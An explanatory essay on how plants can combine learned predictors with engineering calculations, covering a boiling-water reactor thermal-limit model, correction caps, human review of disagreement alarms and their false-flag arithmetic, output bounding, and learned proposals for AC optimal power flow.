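The largest error in five cycles does not bound future errors, however. Even if the cycles were all alike, a sixth would have a one-in-six chance of exceeding it. If the letters run in date order, as the unfinished cycle E suggests, the worst error in the offline column rose slightly from cycle A to B, rose by a lot in C, and rose again in D. The corrected values also reached new maximums in B and C.

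### Problems with the test

Blue Wave AI Labs, which sells the tool, employs all three authors. It also employs all ten people who wrote a 2025 conference paper on the same problem, listed by the American Nuclear Society. An outside group has more incentive to look for cycles where the correction fails, but vendors know their product and have access to the data, so the affiliation is no reason to dismiss the results.

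Holding out one cycle and training on the rest also lets the network learn from later cycles. A network tested on cycle A may have been trained on cycles B to E, whose data a planner at the time could not have had. The Idaho slides report the same improvement for a test on cycle 17 as the paper does for cycle A, and their training list includes cycles 18, 19 and 20. The list also includes cycle 17 itself, which contradicts the method in the paper and may be a slip. Cycle 20 was the first to use a new fuel design, and engineers planning the first load of a new fuel would have no earlier data on how it behaves in their reactor.

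Cycle E comes closest to a real forecast because it was the latest cycle and was still running. Its mean error fell by 82%, the best result of the five. That is encouraging, although it covers only part of the cycle.

The network also has few independent examples to learn from. Each cycle supplies hundreds of daily records, but they all describe the same core. Gruenwald and colleagues themselves say a whole cycle can be regarded as a single data point, which would leave this study with 11. Blue Wave says its commercial model has about 3.6 million adjustable parameters.

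Tunga and colleagues could also have used a tougher comparison. They measure the network against the raw offline value, but a designer could easily add the average bias from past cycles to that value. If the offline value usually errs in the same direction, this correction might achieve part of the 72%, though probably not all of it, given how much the bias varies.

A fuel load has to meet all three thermal limits. If the critical power ratio is the tightest constraint in a core, a better estimate of single-rod power does not let the designer load less fuel. Tunga and colleagues plan to extend the method to the other two limits.

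### Which figure governs once the reactor is running

The learned value influences the design, but the online calculation still determines whether the running reactor complies with its limits. If the network has underestimated F, the online value will be higher than planned and operators will have to respond. This makes the correction much easier to accept, because a bad prediction costs money and may force a power reduction, but the plant does not use the prediction to judge whether a rod is too hot.

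The drawback is that the first real check comes after the utility has bought and loaded the fuel, when the remaining options are to move control rods or reduce power. The check also depends on the detectors, which can drift.

The Idaho slides describe an incident in which the online value was wrong. The online F had climbed to 0.975 and was approaching the limit, while Blue Wave's model predicted about 0.92. Operators suspected faulty detectors but could not quickly confirm it. Blue Wave ranked the detectors by how suspicious they looked and picked out seven. With those bypassed, the reading fell to 0.955. Staff then recalibrated with the travelling probe, and the reading dropped to 0.92, as the model had predicted.

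This is good evidence that a learned model can be right when the official figure is wrong. Staff used the disagreement as a reason to inspect the instruments rather than simply replacing 0.975 with 0.92, and the recalibrated online value showed which figure was right. It is a little concerning that the plant did not wait for the probe to confirm that the detectors making the margin look small were faulty before bypassing them. If the model had been wrong, bypassing them could have removed a true warning. This is also only one case, chosen by a company that was promoting its product.

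The incident also makes the error figures in the table harder to interpret. Blue Wave reports other periods when the model and the online value diverged after a control-rod movement and agreed again after the next probe run, which suggests that the online value had been wrong. Some of the network's measured error may therefore be error in the online values. The measured error may also be too low, because a network trained on online values may learn their mistakes.

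### Use at Constellation's plants, and what it has saved

Blue Wave AI Labs has worked since 2017 with Constellation, which runs the largest nuclear fleet in the United States. The U.S. Department of Energy's *New AI Tools Could Save Constellation Reactor Fleet Millions* (2024) describes tests of three tools at the Peach Bottom and Limerick stations from 2022, part of a $6 million project the department supported. Tunga and colleagues report that a variant of their model is in commercial use at an operating reactor. In an undated announcement, Blue Wave describes long-term adoption across Constellation's boiling-water fleet, which had 14 reactors in 2022.

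The clearest reported benefit comes from Limerick 2 in 2023, apparently the same incident as in the slides. According to the Department of Energy, the plant took the suspect sensors offline and kept running, and the next calibration confirmed that their readings had been wrong. The department does not give a dollar figure for the benefit.

Blue Wave AI Labs' *AI Accelerates Nuclear Industry Resurgence, Sparks 2nd Major Innovation Award* makes larger claims. It refers to savings of "tens of millions of dollars annually" for nuclear fleets, but its list of benefits mentions only "millions", and it gives no breakdown by plant. Jim Tusar, a manager at Constellation, says in the same release that the model gives engineers the confidence to order the proper amount of new fuel. One would expect that benefit from the margin arithmetic, but neither company has said how many fuel bundles were saved.

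The widely quoted $80 million in savings is a projection that the Department of Energy attributes to Blue Wave. The department describes it as nearly $80 million over three years if all 32 American boiling-water reactors adopt the tools. NucNet reported up to $80 million a year, three times as much. The department's figure averages about $0.8 million per reactor per year for all three tools combined. That would still be worth having, but it is small compared with a fuel bill of up to $100 million per cycle.

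In 2025 the IAEA gave an innovation award to Blue Wave and the utilities Constellation and Southern Nuclear for the thermal-limit tool. Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* (2025) repeats the company's figure of less than 0.75% average bias for key metrics. That is lower than the mean error in any of the five cycles in the table, which ranged from about 0.8% to 1.6% of the limit. The tool may have improved since those cycles, but the announcement includes no results by cycle to compare.

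### Adding a correction and capping it

The general form of the idea is short. If C is the calculation's result and r is the learned correction, then the plant uses

V = C + clip(r, −k, +k)

where clip limits r to at most k in either direction, as rule (d) does for the vessel with k = 4. Some designs use a smooth cap instead. *Learning Physics from an Imperfect Ancestor* (2026), which is about neural networks that solve physics equations, adds α·tanh(Δ) to a trusted starting estimate, where Δ is the network's raw output. The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so the result can never move further than α from the estimate. With α = 4 degrees, raw outputs of −0.5, −1 and −3 would lower the vessel's temperature by about 1.8, 3.0 and 4.0 degrees.

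Tunga and colleagues do not describe a cap. Their network outputs a whole new map, but engineers could afterwards clip the correction, which is the difference between that map and the offline one. Choosing the cap k would be awkward because a larger one would correct more error but also allow more harm. With k = 0.05, even a perfect network would leave 0.042 of a 0.092 error uncorrected, while a badly wrong one could raise the error to 0.142.

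A sensible compromise is to cap upward and downward corrections differently. For a fuel design, a correction that raises F makes the designer more cautious, so engineers could allow up to 0.09 upwards but only 0.02 downwards. A faulty network could then waste fuel but could not make them underestimate the heat by much. Setting the downward cap to zero gives the one-way rule from the previous section. With a tight downward cap, the plant gives up most of the savings in any core where the offline value is too high.

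Engineers also have to decide where the correction enters the calculation. Mukherjee, Giridhar and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *On the Automatic Discovery of Optimal Hybrid First Principles*, distinguish parallel designs, in which the physics and the learned model receive the same inputs and work separately, from series designs, in which the output of one is an input to the other. They cite earlier work in which series designs extrapolated better. A learned model can also estimate a quantity inside the physics. In the vessel, it could estimate the thickness of the scale on the wall, and the temperature would still be calculated from the heat balance, so the result would conserve energy.

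All these designs rely on the correction being easier to learn than the full quantity. *Theory Foundation of Physics-Enhanced Residual Learning* (2025) explains why it often is. If the physics captures the main trend, the remainder is smaller and smoother, so a network can fit it with less error. But the paper assumes this lower training error rather than deriving it for every physics model. If the calculation is poor, the remainder may be as complicated as the original problem.

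### Outside the training range

The largest recent test concerns critical heat flux, the boiling threshold described earlier. *Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Critical Heat Flux Models* applied learned corrections, trained only on single tubes, to 4,863 experiments on bundles of rods. About half of the bundle cases lay outside the region covered by the tube data, and nearly two thirds did when the inputs included heated length. The base calculations were a standard lookup table and an older formula, the Bowring correlation.

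| Method | Median error on tubes | Median error on bundles |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table alone | 11.9% | 23.5% |
| Table + correction from local conditions | 6.9% | 15.5% |
| Table + correction that also uses heated length | 5.1% | 21.8% |
| Bowring formula alone | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| Bowring + correction from local conditions | 7.7% | 28.7% |

All three corrections still improved on their own base calculation, but an engineer relying on tests on tubes would have chosen the wrong one. The correction that used heated length was the most accurate on tubes but lost nearly all its advantage on bundles. The quality of the base calculation also matters more outside the range of the data. The corrected Bowring formula was almost as good as the corrected table on tubes, but on bundles it did worse than the uncorrected table.

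The direction of the errors matters as well. *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles* (Furlong, Salko and colleagues, 2026) compared similar models on eight bundle tests. The plain lookup table was too low in every test, by 21% on average, which is safe because it makes the fuel look closer to its limit than it is. The corrected table was much more accurate but too high in six of the eight tests. Its reported mean error was 1.3%, but positive and negative errors cancel in that figure, and the average size of the error works out at 6.4%. Removing the bias also removed an unintended safety margin, so a plant that adopts such a correction has to add an explicit one. In the larger study, the corrected table still tended slightly towards the safe side.

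A small greenhouse experiment shows how hard it can be to tell when a model has left its training range. In *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) trained a physics model with a learned correction on temperatures up to 29.7 °C. The physics model alone was consistently poor, partly because it ignored heat loss through the walls. The corrected model lost accuracy in the tests beyond its training range, but it did slightly better in a test that reached 33.3 °C than in one that reached only 30.0 °C. In the cooler test, the heater stayed off for long periods, a pattern the training data had not covered. An alarm based only on temperature would have wrongly treated the warmer test as the greater concern.

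### Designing against a learned value

A model can also mislead designers inside its training range. Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026), in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, simulated a chemical plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and glues. They kept the known mass balances and let neural networks learn the reaction rates. The trained models predicted concentrations to within about 2%, and 20 training runs from different starting points gave almost identical predictions. But when an optimiser used the models to find the most profitable operating point, the point chosen with the worst model lost nearly 30% of the available profit. The points chosen with a conventional model, which had the right form of rate law and nine fitted constants, lost about 1% at most, even with noisy data.

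Optimisers search for the options with the best predicted results, and some of those predictions are wrong. The same could happen with fuel. Suppose engineers compare 100 core designs that all have a true F of 0.95, and the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.01. The lowest predicted F will typically be about 0.025 too low. Similar designs would share much of their error, which would reduce the effect, but the engineers would still tend to choose a core whose F the network underestimates.

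The offline calculation has the same weakness. However, designers normally use it to help choose cores, and if they did so for the past cores, its errors in Tunga and colleagues' table already include this effect. The network's errors do not include it if the network played no part in choosing those cores. A fairer test would have engineers design cores using the network, then compare its predictions with the online values over the following two years.

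## The view that a person should settle disagreements

A fixed authority rule always gives the plant a figure to run on, but does not require anyone to find out why the two figures differed. Supporters of a third view would not automatically accept either layer's figure. They treat a large gap as a sign that something in the plant, the instruments or the models has changed, and they want trained staff to work out what.

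The comparator cannot identify the cause of the 7-degree gap in the vessel, but staff may be able to, and each cause needs a different response. They would clean off scale, recalibrate a drifting flow meter and leave a deliberately cautious calculation alone. To find the cause, an operator can read a second flow meter, look up the last cleaning date or phone the technician who worked on the heater that morning. The best real example is the case of the faulty detectors at the boiling-water reactor, where staff inspected the instruments because the official and learned figures differed.

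### A response procedure

For the vessel, the procedure might run as follows:

1. The screen shows 291 and 284 side by side, along with the usual gap between them.
2. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the comparator raises a flag.
3. The plant moves to a cautious default. It runs on the higher figure, and the controller lowers the heat enough to stop the temperature rising.
4. The operator works through a short list of checks, such as the second flow meter, recent maintenance and whether the readings are inside the predictor's training range.
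5. If the operator cannot explain the gap within 30 minutes, the shift supervisor takes over and the default stays in place.
6. Staff record the cause, which figure was right and how they found out.

Adelard sets out a similar sequence for AI errors in general. It separates controlling an error, which means stopping further harm, from correcting it so that it does not recur. Step 3 controls the error before anyone knows the cause, and is probably the most important step because people can then take their time over the rest. Adelard also calls for logs that let staff trace a result back to its data, and a way to return to a trusted state.

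Adelard recommends that operators challenge the system whenever they feel it necessary, even if the investigation finds no fault. That is reasonable advice for an occasional doubt, but the investigations become a lot of work when a comparator flags disagreements all day.

### How many flags are real

Suppose 1 in 10,000 predictions is dangerously wrong, and the comparator catches 95% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 10,000 comparisons it raises 0.95 real flags on average and about 100 false ones:

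share of flags that are real = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.94%

So fewer than 1 flag in 100 is real. If the plant runs a comparison every 5 minutes, or 288 a day, staff see about three flags a day and a real error about every five weeks. If each flag takes ten minutes to check, they spend nearly 18 hours checking flags for every real error they find.

The main cause is that the errors are rare. If 1 prediction in 100 were dangerously wrong, about half of the same comparator's flags would be correct. A plant that improves its predictor therefore makes each flag less likely to be correct, unless it also improves the comparator.

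Engineers can raise the threshold to reduce false flags, but the comparator then misses more errors. Suppose the gap in the vessel normally varies around its usual value with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, following a bell curve, and a dangerous error adds 8 degrees. If t is the threshold, measured from the usual gap, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, then

false-flag rate = 1 − Φ(t/2)

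share of errors caught = 1 − Φ((t − 8)/2)

| Threshold t (degrees) | Errors caught | Errors missed per year | False flags per day | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 99.4% | 0.07 | 19 | 0.1% |
| 4.0 | 98% | 0.2 | 6.6 | 0.4% |
| 4.65 | 95% | 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.9% |
| 6.0 | 84% | 1.7 | 0.4 | 6% |
| 7.0 | 69% | 3.2 | 0.07 | 23% |

Raising the threshold from 4.65 to 6 degrees removes most of the false flags but more than triples the missed errors. The higher threshold could still be safer, because staff who are tired of false flags may dismiss real ones. If they dismiss a third of the real flags at 4.65 degrees, they catch only about 64% of dangerous errors, compared with 84% if they take every flag seriously at 6 degrees.

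Another option is to wait for two flags in a row before raising an alarm. If the normal variation in successive comparisons were independent, false alarms would fall to about one a month, and the comparator would still catch 90% of the errors that last through both comparisons. In practice, a large but harmless gap will often still be there five minutes later, so false alarms would fall by less. Waiting also delays every real alarm.

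The arithmetic also supplies the best argument for involving a person, which is that a flag is weak evidence by itself but a good reason to look at another instrument. Suppose an operator follows up a flag with a check that is as accurate as the comparator and fails independently of it. If the check also indicates an error, the chance that the error is real rises from under 1% to 47%. A further check of the same quality would raise it to 99% if it agreed. If the first check finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,000.

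The records from step 6 show how many flags were false, which helps engineers set the threshold. They do not show the missed errors, because nobody investigates a comparison without a flag. Spot checks would hardly help, since only 1 comparison in 200,000 contains a missed error. To find these errors, the plant would need later measurements, such as readings from a temporary probe at the hottest point.

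### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

This view assumes that staff judge the flags well, but they may follow wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject correct advice (under-reliance). Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which plant operators see a learned predictor and an engineering calculation disagree about a limit, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

The most worrying result is from nursing. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to rate their concern for ten intensive-care patients, with or without an AI prediction of an emergency. Their article for AI Frontiers, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), reports that, compared with working without AI, participants separated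 emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A fall of more than 100% means they were more concerned about the stable patients than about the emergencies.

Participants could see the vital signs and laboratory results throughout, and some also saw notes highlighting the relevant data. The notes made little difference when a prediction was also shown. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction, displayed as a solid red bar, outweighed all the other information. This is a serious problem for the third view, which depends on people using context to correct a wrong figure. Some of the misleading predictions concerned cases that nurses handled easily without help. However, most participants were students, and they had no procedure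 for deciding what to check.

The opposite problem appeared in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 possible alarms, described by Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*. The 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, trained for an hour and then dealt with three faults, such as a failed nitrogen valve. One of the four groups had the written procedures on screen and an AI system that suggested what to do.

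Many in that group preferred the written procedures, and some turned to the AI only when time was short. Those who tried to follow both sometimes became confused, thought the two conflicted even though much of the content was the same, and stopped using the AI. Amazu and colleagues report these observations without counts or effect sizes, so it is unclear how common the problem was. In a smaller example from a working plant, operators of the butadiene column in Yokkaichi asked whether they could stop a controller that was running the column well.

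In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none did so exclusively, because other alarms kept sounding. This matters for any response procedure because a disagreement flag would also compete with other alarms for attention during an upset, when a real disagreement would be most important. Some participants also missed the AI's suggestions at first.

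Studies with professional operators are fewer and mostly test whether advice helps. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports a 1991 experiment in which an aid built from written rules improved nuclear operators' diagnoses on a full-scale reactor simulator at Halden in Norway. Idaho National Laboratory ran two simulator studies of a fault-detection aid with three licensed crews. Three crews are enough to reveal a confusing screen but far too few to measure how people respond to a rare wrong prediction. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 papers and noted that nobody had yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear operations affect trust in language models. They are comparing university students with Idaho employees, which may show how far results from students apply to industry employees.

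### Whether a second figure helps

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments in which online workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The AI adviser was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. In the first experiment, with 428 people, adding a second opinion reduced over-reliance by 0.26 to 0.44 standard deviations but increased under-reliance, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. The second experiment, with 516 people, gave similar results whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or from another AI.

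Lu and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit largely to second opinions that disagreed when the AI was right, which is the false-flag problem again. Workers had three times as many chances to reject good advice as bad, so a small rise in needless doubt could cancel a larger gain from catching bad advice. In a plant where fewer than 1 flag in 100 is real, the imbalance would be far larger. The cautious default limits the damage, because needless doubt then reduces output rather than making the vessel hotter.

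A third experiment, with 336 people, let some workers ask for a second opinion. Those who asked relied less on wrong advice without rejecting correct advice more often, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. People who choose to ask may differ from those who do not, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups.

Agreement can mislead people too. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict, and half also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details. Those who saw the separate verdicts followed correct advice more often (74.7% compared with 69.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% compared with 41.9%). These differences came from cases where the two verdicts agreed, and seeing them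 conflict made no measurable difference to people's decisions.

Mishra and colleagues set the AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not the verdicts agreed, so participants lost nothing by ignoring a conflict. A gap between a predictor and a calculation would normally give operators some information, and they could learn how much from past flags. The result about agreement is harder to dismiss, because if a faulty sensor feeds bad data to both the predictor and the calculation, staff who see two matching figures may be more confident than staff who see one.

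Even the best group made the right decision only 66.9% of the time, when always following the AI would have given 75%. People overrode correct advice more than twice as often as they overrode wrong advice. An operator with a second instrument has better evidence than someone looking at photographs of a car, but the experiment does not support the idea that human review improves a decision by default.

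Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate outputs only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for reliability. Step 1 of the procedure would change so that the screen showed one figure in normal running and both after a flag. The drawback is that operators could no longer watch a gap slowly widen, although engineers could still follow it offline.

A third estimate might help break a tie. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI models, each 70% accurate, on tasks such as predicting a person's income. Small panels improved accuracy over a single adviser, but larger ones brought no further gain. People relied too much on unanimous panels, a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, and wide disagreement confused them. For the vessel, this suggests adding only one simple, independent estimate.

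### Time, skill and responsibility

The most obvious objection is that people are slow. The vessel is recoverable only up to 297 °C, so if it is at 291 °C and heating at 1.0 °C a minute, the operator has 6 minutes, and the comparison may already be up to 5 minutes late. At 0.2 °C a minute, the operator would have half an hour. Supporters reply that the plant can give the operator more time by holding the temperature steady while staff investigate. That works for the vessel, but three flags a day, each with a 30-minute hold, would take up about an hour and a half, or 6% of running time, nearly always for a false alarm.

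Loss of skill is a problem that develops more slowly. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026), who works on the Halden research project, expects operators to move from manual control towards monitoring and review. He asks whether people who have only ever monitored will be able to step in. *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system* raises a related worry that operators may have too little to do if they only follow advice, or too much if they have to understand and check another system.

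Given the alarm arithmetic, operators can easily become complacent, since a person who has dismissed 100 false flags has good reason to expect the next one to be false. Training can counter this by giving operators practice with real disagreements, which otherwise occur only about once every five weeks across all shifts. Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", that a system could mix good and bad advice at random to keep operators alert. This would be hard to justify on a live plant but would suit a simulator. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) uses data from the formaldehyde simulator to look for behaviour that predicts a correct alarm response, which could let a supervisor step in before an operator makes a mistake.

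But training may not be enough. The nursing researchers argue that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. They recommend testing people and AI together on a mix of cases where the AI does well, does poorly or fails, because an average score can hide rare, severe failures. A plant could run these tests in its training simulator before asking staff to settle disagreements.

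Responsibility can also become unclear. If an operator accepts 284 and the vessel overheats, the plant may blame the operator, the predictor's vendor or the engineer who set the threshold. Adelard recommends documenting who is responsible for each task. The plant could also let one operator keep the cautious figure but require two people to accept a less cautious one. Nuclear News reports that participants in the OECD exercise thought outside access to live plant data would benefit operators and regulators but might shift legal responsibility.

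Supporters also propose staged authority, in which the learned system starts with little freedom and gains more as evidence accumulates. Adelard suggests starting with human-in-command, where the AI acts only when asked and only on specified tasks. For nuclear uses, it considers the most realistic arrangement to be human-in-the-loop, where a person mediates all or key decisions. The early stages give staff practice and produce a record of disagreements. But staff could stop checking after a long period without problems, so the plant needs to measure how well they catch errors before it gives the system more authority.

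### Decisions that suit human judgement

Having a person settle disagreements works best when that person has days or weeks to do it. Designing a fuel load takes about a year, and engineers who find a gap between the learned and calculated margins can rerun the calculation or ask the vendor. They also make far fewer comparisons. A team that checks 100 core designs would expect about one false flag at the 1% rate and could spend a week investigating it.

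If a learned model predicts that a pump bearing will fail but its vibration is within the conventional limit, maintenance staff can inspect the bearing at the next convenient stop. Bye thinks oversight should be easier in offline work because engineers have more time to analyse the implications, but he warns that maintenance mistakes can leave hidden faults that matter later.

In slow control, a person can settle a disagreement about the vessel if the plant can safely hold the vessel's temperature for half an hour and the flags are rare enough for staff to take them seriously. A human decision offers little protection if the plant has no safe way to wait for it.

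This view fails most clearly in fast control. A controller that moves a valve every second makes 86,400 decisions a day, so a 1% false-flag rate would produce 864 false flags. Nobody could investigate that many, and the valve would have moved again before anyone read a flag. Adelard says human-in-the-loop control may not suit rapid decisions, and that oversight of highly autonomous systems may shrink to reviewing logs, trends and periodic checks. Staff can use those reviews to correct thresholds and find recurring faults, but an automatic rule has to decide what the valve does in the meantime.

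## The view that the calculation or fixed limits would do alone

Some people doubt that a plant needs the learned predictor at all. Their best argument is a dilemma. Both halves of it come from Adelard, although Adelard does not conclude that plants should do without AI.

A plant would not need the predictor if its conventional system gave the right answer for every input. But when that system is used to check the predictor and is unreliable for some inputs, it cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones for those inputs, and some errors will get through. Those are probably the inputs for which the plant wanted a predictor. For example, a heat balance that becomes inaccurate as scale builds up cannot show whether the predictor is right about a scaled vessel.

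Engineers also generally prefer the simplest technology that does a job adequately. Adelard writes that conventional software or hardware is probably more appropriate wherever a simple algorithm can determine the right decision. UK nuclear operators have to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Adelard thinks this will be hard to show for an AI system if a conventional one could do the task reliably, or if the AI is only slightly better on some inputs and brings new ways to fail. A trial by UK regulators found that developers should state the benefits of AI compared with traditional technologies, according to ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023).

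### Making every possible output safe

Adelard also describes a way to use AI without judging whether its outputs are correct. Engineers restrict the outputs so that the plant stays safe whichever one the model produces. They may limit the model to a few settings, cap a value in conventional software, or fit a mechanical stop that prevents a valve from opening too far. The plant then operates normally whatever the output, without a comparator or an authority rule. Unlike a safety filter, a fixed bound has to be safe in every state the plant could be in.

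For the vessel, suppose that the hottest point settles at

T = inlet temperature + 2P/F

where P is the heater power in kilowatts and F is the flow in kilograms a second. The inlet temperature can reach 120 °C and the flow can fall to 9. To stay at or below 300 °C in that worst case, the power must not exceed 810 kW, so engineers fit a limiter at 810. On an ordinary day, with an inlet temperature of 110 °C and a flow of 10, the vessel could safely take 950 kW. The cap therefore costs about 15% of the heat.

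Bounding gets harder when the model controls more than one thing. Suppose it also sets the flow, and the inlet is at 110 °C. 900 kW is safe with a flow of 10 (290 °C), and 700 kW is safe with a flow of 8 (285 °C), but 900 kW with a flow of 8 would heat the steel to 335 °C. Adelard therefore requires every combination within the permitted range to be safe. It expects the method to work only where the outputs are simple or physical constraints limit the harm, as with a robot in an enclosure where it can do no damage. With dozens of valves, the safe ranges could become so narrow that the model has little left to optimise.

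Adelard cautions that even a random number generator could pass this safety test. One that picked powers evenly between 0 and 810 kW would never overheat the vessel, but it would average 405 kW, half of what the plant would get by leaving the heater at 810. So the plant needs separate evidence that the model is useful, and the comparison should include cheap alternatives. The sceptics have a very good one in a conventional controller that measures the inlet temperature and flow and solves the formula for P. It could supply the full 950 kW, which a learned model capped at 810 kW could not.

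### Checking an answer and finding one

A check only has to recognise an acceptable answer, which can be much easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but confirming that 89 × 97 is correct is easy. Adelard itself gives this reply to the dilemma. Conventional tools can often check a design that they could not have found, so a model that searches for designs may be useful even if most of its proposals fail.

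Electricity dispatch is a good test of the reply. Grid operators look for the cheapest generator settings that meet demand and keep every voltage, line flow and generator output within its limits, a problem engineers call AC optimal power flow. At each bus i (a point where lines, generators or customers connect), the settings have to satisfy

Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ [Gᵢⱼ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)]

Pᵢ is generation minus demand, V is the size of the voltage, θ is its phase angle, and G and B describe the lines. A similar equation covers reactive power, which supports the voltage but delivers no net energy.

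To find the cheapest settings, a solver must search among the combinations that satisfy these equations and the limits. A power-flow calculation can check a single proposal. It takes the proposed generator powers and voltages as given, solves the equations for the remaining voltages and angles, and compares the results with the limits. This shows whether the proposal is within the limits, but not whether it is the cheapest.

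Bhan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GridSFM*, tried this on a synthetic grid with 10,000 buses. They trained a neural network on 54 smaller grids and then on 100 solved cases from the large one. The network's proposal and the power-flow calculation together took about 0.19 seconds. A full conventional solve took 139 seconds on an ordinary processor and 5.0 seconds on a graphics processor, which does many calculations in parallel. The learned route was about 700 times faster than the conventional solve on the ordinary processor and 26 times faster than the one on the graphics processor. Sceptics can fairly point out that changing the processor and solver software made the conventional method 28 times faster without any learned model.

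The check also found violations. Over 100 test cases, the generators' power outputs stayed within limits, and line flows and voltages exceeded theirs by less than 0.01% on average. But reactive power was outside its limits by an average of 9.3% of the permitted range, so few of the proposals, if any, would pass a strict check. A generator that reaches its reactive limit can no longer hold its set voltage, so the real grid would not settle at the calculated state.

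If the operator runs a full solve after every rejection, the average time is

time = proposal and check + share rejected × full solve

On the graphics processor, rejecting 20% of proposals would take an average of 0.19 + 0.2 × 5.0 ≈ 1.2 seconds. Rejecting all of them would take 5.2 seconds, slightly longer than having no model. An operator can save time by using the rejected proposal as a starting point for the solver. The table gives the solver times that Bhan and colleagues report for the 10,000-bus grid.

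| Method | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor | Cost above the conventional solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solve without the model | 139 s | 5.0 s | none |
| Full solve starting from the proposal | 38 s | 1.0 s | none |
| Moving the proposal to a nearby point within all limits | 25 s | 1.1 s | 0.6% |

When the answer has to meet every limit, the speedup falls from hundreds of times to between about four and six times, which is still useful to an operator who has to solve the problem again every few minutes. On the graphics processor, finishing the full optimisation was as quick as repairing the proposal, so there was no reason to accept the repaired proposal's extra 0.6% in cost.

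There is also a limit to how many iterations a good proposal can save. Across the four grids in the study, the solver needed a median of 26 iterations to confirm the best answer even when it started from that answer. It needed 69 when it started from the network's proposals and about 232 without them.

A bad proposal can be worse than none. On the 10,000-bus grid, the solver finished in all 100 cases without a proposal, but in only 3 when it started from the output of a simpler network. The fallback should therefore be able to discard the proposal and start afresh. On a 6,470-bus grid, even the better network saved no time on an ordinary processor.

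Chen, Knueven and Jones (2026), in *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF*, found a similar pattern on a grid with 9,241 buses. Their neural network corrects the result of a simplified linear calculation, the kind real-time electricity markets use. With a power-flow calculation, it took 0.2 seconds, compared with 8 for the conventional method, but broke some reactive-power limits. With an optimisation step that met every limit, it took 5 seconds, only 1.6 times faster than the conventional method. The violations in the power-flow version averaged only about 0.0002 in the grid's standard units, because the average covers thousands of quantities that were mostly within limits. The largest violation in each case averaged 0.66, or 66 megavars of reactive power.

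Other work also suggests that checking and repairing a predictor's proposals removes much of its speed advantage. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), networks without a power-flow calculation were at least 6,780 times faster than the conventional solver, while those with one were 40 to 140 times faster. *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) notes that restoring a proposal to a valid operating point can offset the speed advantage. Results from small demonstrations can also mislead. In *LUMINA* (2026), violations were close to zero on grids of up to 57 buses but much higher at 500 buses.

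So the reply succeeds against the dilemma, but the practical benefit is smaller than the headline speeds suggest. The reply also applies mainly to proposed actions. The power-flow calculation can test generator settings even when the best ones are unknown, but the heat balance can test whether the steel is at 284 °C only by producing its own estimate. If that estimate were good enough to decide the question, the plant could use it directly.

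### Predicting first and confirming later

Another reply is that a plant can act on a fast prediction immediately and run the slower calculation afterwards. Whether this is safe depends on what happens while the calculation runs. If the vessel is heating at 1.0 °C a minute from 291 °C, a calculation that takes 10 minutes would confirm a mistake 4 minutes too late for the fallback to work.

The reply is more convincing for planning, when nobody acts until the calculation has finished. Bhan and colleagues suggest using their model's output directly for quick screening and passing it to a solver when the limits must hold exactly. Suppose a planner wants to examine 10,000 combinations of demand and equipment failures for the next day. Full solves would take nearly 14 hours at 5.0 seconds each. The learned model and power-flow calculation could rank all the combinations in 32 minutes, and full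 solves of the 200 most worrying ones would take another 17 minutes.

The weakness is in the 9,800 cases that never get a full solve. If the model wrongly ranks three dangerous cases among them, nobody will look at those three. A random sample of 200 of the 9,800 would have only about a 6% chance of including even one. Sceptics could also suggest buying more computers, since 20 graphics processors would finish all 10,000 full solves in about 42 minutes with no ranking errors. The case for the learned model then depends on the price of hardware, and the model has a clear advantage only when there are too many cases for any reasonable number of machines.

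### Forecasts and biased calculations

Some calculations need a prediction as an input. To plan tomorrow's dispatch, an operator needs a forecast of tomorrow's demand, which the power-flow equations do not provide. Adelard gives accurate modelling of near-future electricity demand as an example of work that AI might do but that would otherwise take too many people to be practical.

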